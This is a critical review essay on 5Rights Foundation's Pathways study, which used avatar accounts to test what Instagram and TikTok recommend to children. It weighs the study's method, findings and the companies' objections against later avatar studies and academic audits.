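# 5Rights Foundation's Pathways study of recommender systems and children

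## How the study was carried out

*Pathways*, by the British charity 5Rights Foundation, is a study of how the design of social media shapes what children see and do online. The research agency Revealing Reality did the fieldwork across the UK in 2020. In the best-known part, researchers posed as teenagers to open Instagram and TikTok accounts and recorded what the two services showed them. 5Rights published the results in July 2021, when the UK's Online Safety Bill was still a draft. The charity uses "pathway" to mean an automated route from ordinary use of a service to harmful content or contact.

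People still cite the study five years later, largely because of its method. The agency, Revealing Reality, used test accounts it calls avatars. Each is a social media account that researchers run and that copies a real child's age, followed accounts and reported behaviour. The agency's *What are avatars in research good for?* describes *Pathways* as its first commission to use them. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, paid for a trial of the technique in early 2023, which is described in Revealing Reality's *Avatar Methodology Pilot study*. The newest study in this line, Revealing Reality's *Exploring what children can see on social media in Mexico* (2026), openly builds on *Pathways* and adds the service X.

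5Rights campaigns for children's rights online, so it had a stake in the findings. The charity says it began in 2012 as a campaign by the film-maker Beeban Kidron, became a foundation in 2018 and has never accepted money from technology companies. Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, chaired the charity when *Pathways* appeared and wrote the report's preface. Peter Wanless, a former head of the children's charity NSPCC, succeeded her in June 2025, as 5Rights Foundation (2025) announced. The main funders of the research were the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund and the Pointline Foundation. Revealing Reality, the agency that wrote the research chapters, had spent seven years tracking children's media use for Ofcom. The charity added the preface, an executive summary and eleven recommendations, which are considerably more emphatic than the agency's chapters.

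### How a recommender system learns

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks the posts, videos and accounts a service offers a user, based on the user's past behaviour. Its choices fill the recommended feed, which is the explore page on Instagram and the For You page on TikTok. Instagram also has a home feed, which in this study meant posts from accounts the user already follows, with adverts between them.

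5Rights Foundation reproduced TikTok's own list of the signals behind its recommendations. The list covers how long a user watches a video, whether they replay it, which videos they like or share, which accounts they follow, what they post or write in comments, and their language, country and type of device. TikTok gives a lot of weight to watching a long video to the end and little to living in the same country as the video's maker. The system uses these signals to estimate how likely the user is to be interested in each available video, and puts the most likely first. To find videos similar to those that already held the user's attention, it also uses captions, hashtags, soundtracks and the habits of other users who watched the same videos.

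The system then uses whatever the user does with the new feed to rank the next one. Someone who finishes two boxing clips and flicks past a recipe will get more boxing, and if they watch those clips too, the system has more evidence that they like it. A new account gives the system almost no data, so Revealing Reality added information about each child in stages and watched what changed. Even an account that only scrolls supplies some data, though, because viewing time also counts.

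### Designers, children and stand-ins for children

In the first of the study's three strands, Revealing Reality interviewed nine people who build digital products, including product managers, creative directors, designers and engineers, about how they make design decisions. They described working to commercial targets for increasing time spent on the product, the number of users and their activity. "Companies make their money from attention," a strategy director told the researchers. The agency then sorted common product features into ten design strategies, such as endless feeds that take no effort to continue and public counts of likes and followers. All nine interviewees worried about how such products affect users. Interviews with nine anonymous people at unnamed companies are decent evidence of the pressures that some designers feel, but not of how Instagram or TikTok had set up its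 recommendations in late 2020.

In the second strand, the researchers interviewed 21 children and young people aged 12 to 18 in the summer of 2020. Children forget and conceal things, so the researchers also collected screen recordings, app-usage data and records of social media activity. They recruited participants by how much social media the children said they used, and made sure to include some who had talked to strangers online, edited pictures of themselves, or seen explicit or upsetting content. This is a sensible way to learn how such experiences unfold, but it cannot show how common they are, and any avatar that copies a child from this group starts from a heavier or more troubled pattern of use than average.

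Neither set of interviews could isolate what the services themselves contribute, since a child who sees diet posts may have looked for them or may have friends who send them. The researchers ruled out varying what a child likes and follows to see what comes back, for two reasons. Deliberately steering a child towards possible harm would be unethical, and an adult who sees a child come to harm has a duty to step in, which would end the experiment. Passive recording also raises problems. Revealing Reality's *‘Mystery shopping’ the digital world* notes that the agency often records adults' phones for 24 hours at a stretch, and asks what a researcher should do if a child's recording contains a nude picture. For the third strand of the study, the agency therefore made the platforms the subject of the research and used avatars instead of children.

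### The 26 accounts

Revealing Reality's *Avatars annex*, a set of slides, describes the design most fully and includes a chart of every account. It lists 22 child accounts and 4 adult ones. Eighteen of the child accounts copy only four of the 21 interviewees. The other four child accounts and all the adult accounts are controls, which followed nobody and were used to record what the services push to an inactive user.

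| Model | Avatars and registered ages | Instagram accounts | TikTok accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrie, 17 | Ciara (17), Claire (17), Clara (15), Charlotte (15) | 4 | 2 |
| Lara, 13 | Laura (13), Lindsey (13) | 2 | 2 |
| James, 14 | Jordan (14), Justin (14) | 2 | 2 |
| Jack, 14 or 15 | Oscar (15), Owen (15) | 2 | 2 |
| None (child controls) | Niamh (15), Nathan (16) | 2 | 2 |
| None (adult controls) | Natalie (30), Nick (25) | 2 | 2 |
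| **Total** | | **14** | **12** |

The documents are inconsistent on a few details. A note in the annex lists only three "baseline" avatars, two children and one adult, but the chart shows two adults. Jack is 14 in the main study and 15 in the annex. According to 5Rights' summary, every avatar was registered at the age of the person it was modelled on, but Clara and Charlotte were registered as two years younger than Carrie, their model. The researchers did this deliberately, because Carrie had been younger when weight-loss posts took over her Instagram and they wanted to know whether a lower registered age would change what the app recommended.

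The researchers ran most avatars in identical pairs, with the same follow list and the same schedule of actions, each on its own device so that cookies could not leak from one to another. Pairing is good practice because it shows whether a result was a fluke of one account. But a second copy of James provides no evidence about any other boy. For conclusions about children in general, the sample is four, all from a group that the agency had picked for their experiences. In its Mexican study, Revealing Reality acknowledges that the method cannot establish "what will be shown, how often, or to how many children".

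### One avatar, day by day

The annex describes the whole test for one account, "Jordan". Jordan was a 14-year-old on Instagram, modelled on James, a boy from Belfast who hoped to become a professional boxer and used the app to build a following.

The passive phase ran from 17 to 19 November 2020. The researchers registered Jordan with James's age and also wrote it in the profile's public description. They gave Belfast as the location and chose a picture that fitted James's interests. Then they scrolled the explore page for five minutes a day without liking or following anything.

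On 20 November the researchers copied the list of accounts James followed. Working from a screen recording, they took up to 400 of them and kept only verified accounts, brands, meme or fan pages, and accounts with more than 5,000 followers. Jordan ended up following boxers and other athletes, female models, influencers, meme pages and people who post about money. Revealing Reality calls the selection a random sample on one slide and the first 400 accounts on another. The first 400 depend on the list's order, so they may not resemble the whole list as a random sample should.

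The filter probably mattered more than the order. It rightly removed the ordinary people James knew, since they had not agreed to take part. But a real 14-year-old's home feed mixes the models with classmates and cousins. Jordan's had only public figures like the models, and this would tend to push both feeds towards commercial and sexualised material.

From 23 to 27 November the researchers liked posts and followed accounts "at random". Each day they spent five minutes on the app, liked three or four posts from the home feed, followed two or three accounts that Instagram suggested, and scrolled the explore page. Their choices were not truly random, since the posts they liked were usually memes or pictures of semi-naked women, and the accounts they followed were usually the first two suggestions that were verified or had over 5,000 followers. In effect they accepted what the app showed them,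 which already reflected the follow list. This phase therefore shows what happens to a user who goes along with the app's suggestions, and a choosier child might have avoided some of that content.

The third phase, from 30 November to 2 December, took six minutes a day. The researchers liked two posts from the home feed and three from the explore page, and followed two recommended accounts, all in line with the child's interests. For Jordan, they took this to mean sexualised images of women. James had told them that he liked photographs of female models, but he had also mentioned sport and fitness. Acting on only one of three interests makes it dominate the explore page sooner than it would for a boy who spread his likes across all three, so the design exaggerates the result.

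In the final phase, from 3 to 16 December, the researchers typed in search terms instead of waiting for recommendations. Each avatar had three terms connected with one kind of harm. For Jordan, they searched "bodygoals" on 3 December, "peachy" on 9 December and "porn" on 16 December, and visited the explore page on 4, 8 and 15 December to see whether the searches had changed it. They spaced out the searches to give the recommendations time to change. Daily sessions lasted six minutes for searching and five for scrolling. For the third term, the researchers also tried variant spellings in case Instagram had blocked the usual one.

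Search results show what a child can find by looking, not what the recommender system offers unasked. The search terms came from what the interviewed children, as a group, said they had seen, and "porn" goes some way beyond the tastes that the study reports for James. Searches also feed the recommender system, so from 3 December onwards Jordan's explore page reflected searches as well as likes and follows. Between searches the researchers mostly scrolled, but on 8 December they opened the profile of a woman whose pictures all emphasised her breasts. Like a search, that click signals interest and pushes up the amount of similar content recommended.

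### What the avatars could not do

Because the accounts were live on services that real children use, the researchers set themselves rules. They would not follow or befriend children's private accounts. They would not message or otherwise interact with anyone, since that would mean deceiving people. They would not like or follow anything illegal or obviously harmful, in case this helped it spread to real teenagers. They also had a procedure ready in case a stranger sent them illegal images, but never needed it.

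The avatars were not allowed to send messages, so the findings understate contact with strangers. A stranger's approach ended at the first message, whereas a child might have answered. (In the later trial for Ofcom, Revealing Reality allowed a single neutral reply to accounts that appeared to belong to adults.) The ban on liking harmful material also makes the findings too low, because a child drawn to self-harm posts would presumably like some of them and be shown more. Avoiding other children could skew the findings in either direction. It hides whatever friends share with one another, good or bad, and gives public accounts a larger share of the feed than they would have in a real child's.

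Registering true ages probably also made the results understate what children who lie about their age are shown. All 12 children whom the agency interviewed for the Mexican study had accounts that listed them as adults, and such accounts miss any protection that a platform reserves for minors. But the test needed true ages, because otherwise Instagram and TikTok could have replied that they had no way of knowing the users were children.

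The short time the accounts were active is the hardest limitation to judge. The annex gives a maximum of ten minutes of activity a day, while Revealing Reality's article on mystery shopping gives six. By the schedule above, Jordan was active for about an hour and a half in the whole month, while James spent up to five hours a day on TikTok alone. The recordings for all 26 accounts total a little over 17 hours, or about 40 minutes per account. More time would likely have increased exposure in absolute terms, but not necessarily as a share of the feed. Five likes in six minutes, all on one theme, give the system a very clear signal, which hours of idle watching would have blurred with football, jokes and songs. The agency admits that it does not know whether longer sessions would have made bad outcomes more or less likely.

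Either company could have changed its product in the seven months between Jordan's last search and the report's publication, so the researchers ran one more avatar shortly before publication. They got much the same result.

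## What the avatars were shown and what 5Rights concluded

Strangers sent the avatars some of the harmful material, Instagram recommended some, and the researchers found the worst of it by searching. 5Rights cited the adverts on the same accounts as proof that the platforms knew they were dealing with children.

### Messages from strangers

5Rights Foundation reported that all ten Instagram avatars modelled on real children received direct messages from accounts they did not follow. Strangers added six of them, the four boys and two of the girls, to group chats containing links to paid pornography or pornographic dating sites. Justin, one of the two copies of James, got three messages linking to paid pornography a day after the researchers copied James's follow list. Within two days of that step, all four boys had received such links.

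Many of the other messages were ordinary marketing. Music accounts wrote to three of the girls, a clothing brand asked Ciara and Claire to "collab", and someone promoted basketball shoes to Jordan. The avatars also gained followers as soon as they began following people. Accounts advertising cannabis followed Jordan and Justin, and pages that posted racist and derogatory memes followed Oscar and Owen. On 23 November, Jordan's first day of liking posts, Revealing Reality counted 15 new followers.

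The charity's executive summary says that adults offered pornography to boys, and music and clothes to girls. That contrast is too simple, given the two girls in the group chats. The summary also describes the senders as adults, but the researchers never replied to anyone and had only the profiles as evidence. One of the interviewed teenagers, 16-year-old Darius, regularly got messages from pornographic "bot" accounts, and 5Rights itself mentions automated sellers of pornography in its recommendations. Links to paid sites that reach four new accounts within two days look more like bulk spam than like adults seeking particular children. Such spam still puts pornography one tap away from a 14-year-old, but it is a different danger from grooming, for which the avatars provide little evidence.

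5Rights also overstated how quickly the avatars were offered pornography. In its press release for the launch, *Child accounts shown harmful content within hours, new study finds*, the charity wrote that adults had offered the avatars pornography "within hours". Many avatars did hear from strangers within hours of signing up, but the study's count of days to the pornographic links starts when the follow lists were copied, which in Jordan's case was three days after registration.

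### What Instagram recommended

A platform can say that other people are responsible for the messages strangers send, but not for its own recommendations. All the study's detailed examples come from Instagram's explore page. The researchers also made general statements about TikTok's For You page, but they published no example of a For You page changing.

Before an avatar followed anyone, the explore page consisted mostly of scenery, nature and architecture. Ciara, registered as 17, then followed the accounts that Carrie followed, and the page filled with celebrities, astrology, and hair and beauty tips. Up to this point Ciara had not liked or followed anything about fitness or weight loss. In the next phase, when the researchers acted on Carrie's reported interests, events went as follows:

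1. Instagram recommended a post about diets from a sportswear brand, and the researchers liked it.
2. Instagram immediately suggested similar accounts to follow, about fitness and exercise.
3. On the same day, the explore page offered a before-and-after post from a weight-loss account, and the researchers followed that account.
4. Instagram suggested more weight-loss accounts. The explore page began to show more weight-loss stories and tips, exercise and body sculpting, with noticeably slim bodies, some of which seemed to have been edited.

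Instagram suggested both the diet post and the weight-loss account, and new suggestions came straight after each action, so the system was almost certainly responding. The sequence also resembles what Carrie remembered. It is much less clear that one like and one follow were enough to change the whole page, because the schedule for this phase called for five likes and two follows a day, and the study lists fitness among the interests that the researchers acted on. The researchers published descriptions and screenshots but no count of weight-loss posts before and after, so the evidence supports an increase but doesn't establish its size.

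The researchers repeated the exercise with Charlotte, who was registered as 15, two years younger than the previous avatar. The lower age gave her no visible protection, and Instagram again recommended fitness and weight-loss posts. After the researchers liked and followed some of them, the explore page filled with diet tips, before-and-after comparisons and pictures that emphasised thinness.

In *5Rights launches new research project*, 5Rights Foundation answered questions raised after the launch and wrote that paid advertising was the only notable difference between what adult and child avatars received. But the adult accounts were all inactive controls, so none of them ever liked a diet post. The comparison therefore cannot show whether Instagram treats a 15-year-old interested in dieting differently from a 30-year-old with the same interest.

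Jordan's explore page changed in a similar way to Ciara's, and readers can follow the change closely in the annex's daily notes.

| Date | What the researchers had done | What the explore page mainly showed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Registered the account | Travel, architecture, animals, some couples |
| 19 November | Scrolled for three days | Animals, nature and cities, with some female models, one of them naked |
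| 23 November | Copied James's follow list and begun liking posts | Women posing, muscular men, boxing, animals |
| 27 November | Liked and followed for five days | Many women, in less explicit pictures than on the home feed |
| 1 December | Begun choosing sexualised images | Women in around 80% of posts, mostly in little clothing |
| 2 December | Continued to do so | Boxing and women, with some body transformations |
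| 15 December | Made two searches | Very muscular bodies and exaggerated features |

According to the notes from the first three days, Instagram showed a naked model to an account that was registered to a 14-year-old and had not yet liked or followed anything. But most of the page was still harmless, which does not fit the press release's claim of a "stream of harmful content" within 24 hours. Kidron's preface also claims that a child who merely pauses on a video will get a flood of similar ones. The researchers never tested pausing by itself, and after scrolling alone, Jordan's page was mostly animals and landscapes.

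James's home feed was already full of sexualised pictures on 23 November, because he followed accounts that posted them, and on 27 November it was still more explicit than the explore page. For that first week, Instagram's recommendations were milder than the posts from accounts James followed. The recommendations became as explicit once the researchers began liking sexualised images, though the 80% figure is for a single day and boxing was prominent again the next. Owen, a copy of Jack, was shown scenery, then baking, memes and some topless men, and then many more sexualised pictures of both women and men.

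### What the avatars found by searching

In the search phase, child accounts reached material that promoted eating disorders, self-harm and suicide, much of it against the platforms' own rules. When the researchers searched Instagram for one term from Clara's account, registered as 15, they saw a warning that they could dismiss with a tap. They then found accounts promoting eating disorders and others selling appetite suppressants. Instagram had blocked another term altogether, but searching for a misspelling of it from Ciara's account led to pro-anorexia posts.

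Revealing Reality later had to correct its account of that misspelling. At the launch, its presenter said that Instagram had generated the altered spelling after the researcher typed the blocked term. 5Rights Foundation explained in a note that the researcher had already typed the altered spelling when the link to the content appeared. The correction substantially changes the criticism of Instagram, from leading a child around its own block to having a block that a child could easily evade.

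Even identical accounts got different results. When the researchers searched for pornography, searches from Justin's account returned explicit sexual images, while those from Jordan's returned mostly underwear and swimwear, with some bare breasts. One account's search results therefore don't reliably predict what another child would find.

The distinction between searching and recommending matters most for self-harm and suicide. 5Rights Foundation's press release accused the companies of "recommending" such material, and the executive summary says the avatars were "served up" with it. But the published examples come from searches, including one from the account of Laura, registered as 13, and none shows a platform recommending self-harm or suicide posts to an avatar that had not looked for them. Facebook, which owned Instagram, drew the same distinction in its reply, quoted in a Guardian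 story that Donestech reproduced as *Researchers find minimal interactions by teen users can trigger a deluge*. 5Rights Foundation's *Just One Click* (2026) reports an unprompted recommendation from the partial repeat of the study in 2022, when an avatar was shown images of knives with a caption about self-harm. In Mexico, too, Revealing Reality's clearest findings of explicit self-harm material came from searches.

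### The adverts

Between posts on the home feed, Instagram showed the child avatars adverts for a revision app, the game Roblox, the Nintendo Switch, an online sweetshop, tampons for teenagers and a government campaign about technical qualifications. Owen's account carried both sexual content and a Home Office advert encouraging young people to recognise and report abuse. Laura's account received the sweetshop, Nintendo and tampon adverts, and the researchers could also use it to find posts about depression and suicide.

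Kidron called the Laura example perhaps the most startling image in the report. The adverts came from the home feed and the suicide material from a search, so Instagram did not choose to place them side by side. 5Rights concludes from the pairing that the company knew Laura was 13, made money from the account on that basis, and still let it reach the suicide material.

Instagram had the avatars' ages because the researchers entered them at registration. The adverts suggest that the platform also used those ages. On their own they are imperfect evidence of this, since adults also buy games consoles and advertisers can target people who follow certain accounts. The reported difference between adult and child avatars helps, but it would be more useful if 5Rights had said whether the child accounts in the comparison were the inactive controls or the ones with 400 follows. In its later article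 on avatars, Revealing Reality claimed only that "in some cases" platforms used age to target advertising but not to keep unsuitable content out of the feed.

### The argument from design

5Rights built these findings into an argument about responsibility. Put as strongly as possible, it runs:

1. Companies tell designers to maximise the time people spend on a product, the number of people it reaches and how active they are.
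2. Designers build features that serve those goals.
3. Children's experiences match the behaviour that the features are meant to produce.
4. The platform knows that a user is a child and applies the features anyway.
5. The risk to that child is therefore a product of design, and the company is answerable for it.

In the nine industry interviews, a product manager said that when a senior person asks for more reach, designers provide it without necessarily considering the consequences. Several interviewees doubted the value of the measures they worked to, because it is easy to count messages and followers but hard to find out whether anyone has made a friend. They also discussed an exception to the goal of increasing the time people spend on an app, an Instagram notice that tells users they have seen all the new posts. One design director did not know how it had been approved and thought the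 person responsible deserved a medal, since it gives people a reason to stop.

Companies turn their goals into features through A/B testing, in which they give two groups of users different versions of a product and keep whichever produces more of the behaviour they want. If endless scrolling keeps people on an app for longer, the company keeps it, even if nobody intends to harm children. 5Rights Foundation can therefore maintain both that the pathways "are not deliberately designed to put children at risk" and that the risks are not accidental, because the companies chose the goals and the harm came from the methods that achieved them. Revealing Reality also inspected the products and noted, for example, that many apps leave privacy settings off by default and let strangers send messages. Those defaults would help to explain what happened in the avatars' inboxes.

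In interviews, the children described experiences that matched the design goals. Otto, 15, averaged 13 hours a day on his phone. Lara, 13, tried to cut down and "kept turning it off and then going back". Jack used a Snapchat feature to add everyone nearby, known or not, because a crowded map of contacts made him look popular. James made his profile public in the hope of a boxing sponsorship, knowing it would bring messages from "old men and that sort of thing". Nearly all the girls no longer felt comfortable posting unedited pictures of themselves.

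These accounts line up with time, reach and activity, but that does not establish causation. Jack lived in a remote part of Wales and could rarely see friends without a lift, and Lara's late nights began during lockdown. At 14, Carrie went looking for weight-loss tips and set up a separate account for them before other users drew her into WhatsApp groups that encouraged extreme dieting. Some of the children also valued what the same features gave them. Bob, 16, felt most himself among musical-theatre fans on Twitter. The researchers conceded that they could not "entirely disentangle which factors are driving differing outcomes".

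The avatars test whether a platform shows a child account more dieting content or sexualised pictures once the account has shown interest in them, and Instagram did. They also test whether the platform uses the registered age to limit such material, and there was little sign of that. They cannot show why anyone built the system this way. A charity's recommender would also recommend more diet posts to a child who liked one, if it learned from likes and had no rule about children. 5Rights needs a commercial motive to explain why the companies had not added such a rule, and its evidence for that motive comes entirely from the interviews.

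The last step is a moral claim, which no experiment could establish. Kidron argues for it by analogy with the rules that stop a publican from serving a child a pint and a drug company from giving a child an adult dose. Society imposes these rules because it anticipates risk, without waiting for proof that a particular child came to harm. By that standard, 5Rights has to show only that the company controlled the feed, knew the user's age and could foresee the danger, not that Instagram made Carrie ill. According to the preface, children do help shape what they see, but nobody can supervise a child all day. Kidron, by then the former chair, still held this view in a 2026 interview, Children and Screens' *Why the internet should be made safer for children*, blaming the business model rather than the technology and welcoming court cases that treat platforms like manufacturers by examining what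 they knew and when.

The analogy works best for pornography, which most people already agree that companies should keep from children. It is harder to apply to most of what Instagram recommended to Ciara and Jordan. A shop can sell a 14-year-old a magazine with diet tips or swimwear models in it, and no single post of that kind is comparable to a pint of beer. Revealing Reality seems to have recognised this. Its *Gamified life* argued that systems which promote popular content favour extreme bodies, and said the agency was often equally worried by the "drip, drip effect" of posts that break no clear rule but come to dominate a child's feed. The case against the platform for recommending such posts has to be about their quantity, which the study did not measure.

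## The companies' objections and the evidence on each

Facebook made three objections to the study, which LBC's *Social media ‘recommending graphic content to users as young as 13’* (2021), a Press Association story, reported at length. The company's spokesman said the researchers had "drawn sweeping conclusions about the overall teen experience on Instagram" from a handful of avatars. The spokesman also said that the avatars had searched for or followed the posts the researchers highlighted, rather than having them recommended by Instagram, and that many of the examples predated changes Facebook had made to support people who search for material on self-harm and eating disorders.

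TikTok responded by listing its safeguards and did not dispute the study's method. It had switched off direct messages for under-16s, made the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private by default and given parents control over settings such as search. It had also removed 62 million videos in the first quarter of 2021, 82% of them before anyone watched. People had therefore watched about 11 million of the videos before TikTok removed them, and the figures don't show how many others it missed. More importantly, these measures deal with strangers and with videos that break the rules, so none of them would stop the For You page from filling up with diet videos that the rules allow.

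### Recommended, searched for or followed

Facebook's claim about searching is false as worded. The study's most detailed example is a diet post and a weight-loss account that Instagram put on Ciara's explore page, and 5Rights published screenshots of both. The Guardian paraphrased Facebook more cautiously, in a report reprinted by The Irish Times as *Instagram ‘pushes weight-loss messages to teenagers’*, as saying that "much of" the content came from searches or follows. That version is right, since the suicide, self-harm and pro-anorexia posts came from searches.

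The accounts that were followed also explain much of the content. The sexual posts pictured beside adverts for Roblox and a revision app came from Jordan's home feed, which consisted of posts from accounts he followed. Going by the researchers' schedule, Instagram had suggested only about 16 to 21 of these accounts, compared with up to 400 copied from James.

Kidron's preface blurs the distinction where it matters most. She describes a screenshot in which a child avatar is "being 'targeted'" with adverts for sweets and tampons and, at the same time, with pro-suicide material. The caption under the same screenshot, on page 85 of 5Rights Foundation's report, says only that Laura "was able to search for" posts on a depression theme while receiving the adverts. A few lines later, Kidron accurately writes of a 13-year-old "enabled to access" such content. The agency also blurs the distinction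 in its summary of the avatar chapter, which describes the accounts as being "served" self-harm content.

The wording matters because recommendations and search results need different remedies. If Instagram recommends suicide posts, it has to change how it ranks them, whereas if it returns them in a search, it has to block the term or direct the child to a helpline. Neither failure is trivial. Facebook's reply seems to suggest that children are responsible for what they search for, but when an account registered to a 13-year-old ran a search, Instagram returned posts that its own rules forbade.

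Search boxes also make recommendations. In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness opened seven TikTok accounts in the UK as 13-year-olds, using phones with no search history. The testers turned on restricted mode, a setting meant to limit sexually suggestive content, as Nicolaci da Costa reported for CNN. Three of the seven accounts got sexualised suggestions as soon as the testers used the search bar, and all seven reached pornography within a few clicks, according to Newser's *TikTok Search Prompts Expose Teens to Adult Content* (2025). People vs Big Tech's *TikTok’s parental controls fail to protect children* describes a similar test, in which new accounts in restricted mode received search suggestions promoting self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. A child who taps one of these suggestions is running a search that TikTok proposed. Revealing Reality had to withdraw a roughly similar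 claim about Instagram in 2021, but later tests have supported it for TikTok.

### A handful of accounts

Facebook was right about the numbers, since the study's ten Instagram avatars represent four children. Kidron anticipates the complaint in her preface ("One kid, one screenshot? No.") and offers a second screenshot in response. In the executive summary, the charity argues that the results are "emblematic" of children's experience, are similar across the group and match what Ofcom and the schools inspectorate Ofsted had found.

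How much the small sample matters depends on the claim. If a 15-year-old sent by inspectors buys cider, that one purchase shows that the shop sells alcohol to minors. Similarly, Charlotte's account is enough to show that Instagram would recommend weight-loss posts to a user registered as 15. But Kidron also writes that pathways to self-harm and pornography are "ubiquitous" and that services promote such material "at industrial scale". Those claims require evidence of how many children see the material and how often, which four follow lists can't provide.

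Justin and Jordan, two accounts that were treated identically, got quite different results from the same final search. New posts, randomness in the rankings, or companies testing different versions of a product on different users could explain this. Since two accounts can differ noticeably for reasons unrelated to the child, a difference between avatars of different ages is hard to interpret without knowing how much identical avatars usually differ. Readers cannot work this out because the Revealing Reality annex covers only Jordan in detail.

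The same difficulty affects the claim that adult and child avatars differed notably only in the adverts they received. The adult accounts followed nobody, so their explore pages would have looked nothing like Jordan's, with its boxers and models, however Instagram treated age. The claim makes sense only if 5Rights Foundation was comparing inactive adult avatars with inactive child avatars.

Read that way, the finding is real but small. New accounts registered at 15 and at 30 started from much the same page, so age alone made no visible difference. But that page showed mostly scenery, which children don't need to be protected from. To find out whether Instagram holds diet posts back from minors, the researchers needed an adult account with the same follows and likes as Carrie's. One such account would have been a start, and several would also have dealt with the problem of drifting pairs.

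### What changed after the fieldwork

Facebook was also right that the examples were old, since Jordan's last search took place in December 2020. But the change it cited helps people who search and does not affect recommendations. Warnings were not new, as Clara had already seen one, which she could dismiss with a tap. The researchers ran an extra avatar shortly before publication, and the results were similar to the earlier ones.

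Facebook's new limit on messages was more relevant. By July 2021 it was preventing adults from messaging teenagers who did not follow them, which would have applied to many of the messages the avatars received. 5Rights Foundation accepted after the launch that services had begun to restrict messaging and live streaming, filter "sensitive" content and tighten default settings. It attributed these changes to the impending Age Appropriate Design Code, a UK data protection code for online services that children are likely to use, which came into force that September.

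In 2022 the charity had Revealing Reality repeat parts of the work, under the title *Just One Click*. The researchers interviewed ten children aged 10 to 16, ran avatars modelled on them, and traced "click journeys", in which they searched for one of a child's interests and measured how long it took to reach something unsuitable. Two results bear directly on Facebook's reply:

- An apparent adult sent a pornographic link to an Instagram avatar based on a 15-year-old girl, although the avatar did not follow the sender. 5Rights Foundation suggests that adults get round the messaging rule by registering as children.
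- A search for a common pro-anorexia term produced a warning, and one click past it the researchers found pictures of emaciated bodies. In 2020 they had found the same term blocked outright, so on this point Instagram's protection seems to have become weaker.

Instagram also recommended an image captioned "the pros of anorexia" to an avatar based on Amelia, who was 16. This is the strongest evidence in *Pathways* that Instagram recommended such material rather than only returning it in a search. The recommended self-harm image is harder to interpret because it was shown to an avatar based on Josh, who was 11. Instagram's minimum age is 13, so the account must have used a false age, which 5Rights does not report. The click journeys are weaker evidence still. The researchers got from trampolining to eating-disorder content on TikTok in three clicks, but they chose those clicks while looking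 for harmful content. Without knowing how many other routes did not lead to such content, we cannot tell how likely a child who likes trampolining is to reach it.

The largest change came in September 2024, when Instagram introduced Teen Accounts. These put users registered as under 18 into private accounts with tighter limits on messages and sensitive content. The 2020 recordings predate this change, so they are not evidence about Instagram's present settings for teenagers. Critics soon disputed how well Teen Accounts worked. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) cites one report titled *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*. The protections also apply only to users Instagram identifies as teenagers, and many children give a false age.

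### Later avatar studies

The trial for Ofcom in early 2023 was the first of Revealing Reality's avatar projects in which researchers counted the content they saw. Revealing Reality's *Avatar Methodology* describes 15 accounts on nine services, based on five children aged 4 to 12. The researchers ran each account for 10 to 15 minutes a day for four weeks and sorted 8,000 to 10,000 items into four colour-coded categories. Red meant content very likely to harm anyone, including pornography and encouragement of suicide or self-harm. Amber meant content likely to harm children, yellow meant content unsuitable for younger children, and green covered everything else.

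Most items were green, some were yellow, fewer were amber and none was red. These results are much milder than those in *Pathways*, partly because the studies were designed differently. In 2023 the researchers kept to each child's ordinary interests, whereas in 2020 they had deliberately pursued one theme and finished by searching for it. Even so, every avatar except the four-year-old's encountered something unsuitable or potentially harmful. The oldest girl's avatar received posts about mental health on several services, although she had shown that interest on only one. Most of the accounts were registered as adults' because the children had registered their own that way, so the trial cannot show how platforms treat known minors. The trial was also a test of method, and the researchers warn against treating its results as robust findings.

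For the study in Mexico, Revealing Reality went back to engaging with chosen themes. Between October 2024 and February 2025 it interviewed 12 children and ran ten avatars across TikTok, Instagram and X. Five of the avatars had adult ages, as the children's own accounts did, and ran for five minutes a day over 12 days. The researchers only scrolled for the first four days, then liked and followed posts on a theme such as depression for four days, and then searched for the theme. On the eighth day, before any searches and after less than 40 minutes of use in total, TikTok showed the depression avatar a video that explicitly mentioned suicide. By the tenth day, nearly every video was about sadness, anxiety or hopelessness. Another avatar watched 30 videos in one day, ten of them from people advertising explicit subscription sites.

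These recommendations support the idea of a pathway better than the 2020 searches do, but TikTok made them to accounts it had listed as adults'. The five avatars with children's ages ran for only two days, and the researchers sped up their engagement with risky themes, so a difference between the child and adult accounts could come from age, running time or the faster engagement. Searches allow a fairer comparison because researchers can type the same words into both kinds of account. The platforms blocked some sexual and eating-disorder terms for the child accounts but left a good deal of self-harm material accessible, and Revealing Reality reports that they recommended some of it. On X, the violence in the child's account was almost as intense as in the adult's.

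### Audits that compare minors with adults

Two academic teams have since made the comparison that *Pathways* lacked and measured how often harmful videos appeared. Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, registered accounts at ages 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. They watched each video for about 20 seconds, liked none, and labelled 3,000 by hand. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, used 36 TikTok accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, three per country at each of the ages 13, 16, 19 and 40. They collected 36,971 videos and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label a sample of several thousand. The table gives the share of videos labelled harmful when the accounts only scrolled.

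| Audit | Service | Account aged 13 | Older account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eltaher and colleagues | TikTok | 7.83% | 5.67% (age 18) |
| Eltaher and colleagues | YouTube | 15% | 8.17% (age 18) |
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok, France | 24.5% | 22.5% (age 19) |
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok, Italy | 27.9% | 48.6% (age 19) |
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok, Sweden | 23.7% | 38.4% (age 19) |

The two audits disagree about whether children or adults are shown more harmful material. Eltaher and colleagues found more of it on 13-year-olds' accounts, which would be strong evidence against the companies if it held up. But they used only one account for each combination of service, age and type of use, and the case of Justin and Jordan is a reason to be wary of results from single accounts. Some of their percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of videos out of the 300 that each account watched,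 so it is unclear what they are percentages of. Most of what they labelled harmful was of low severity, a category that includes satire and stand-up comedy on sensitive subjects. On Instagram, the 13-year-old's account got more low-level hate speech than the adult's (5% against 1.33%) but less sexual, violent or otherwise mature material.

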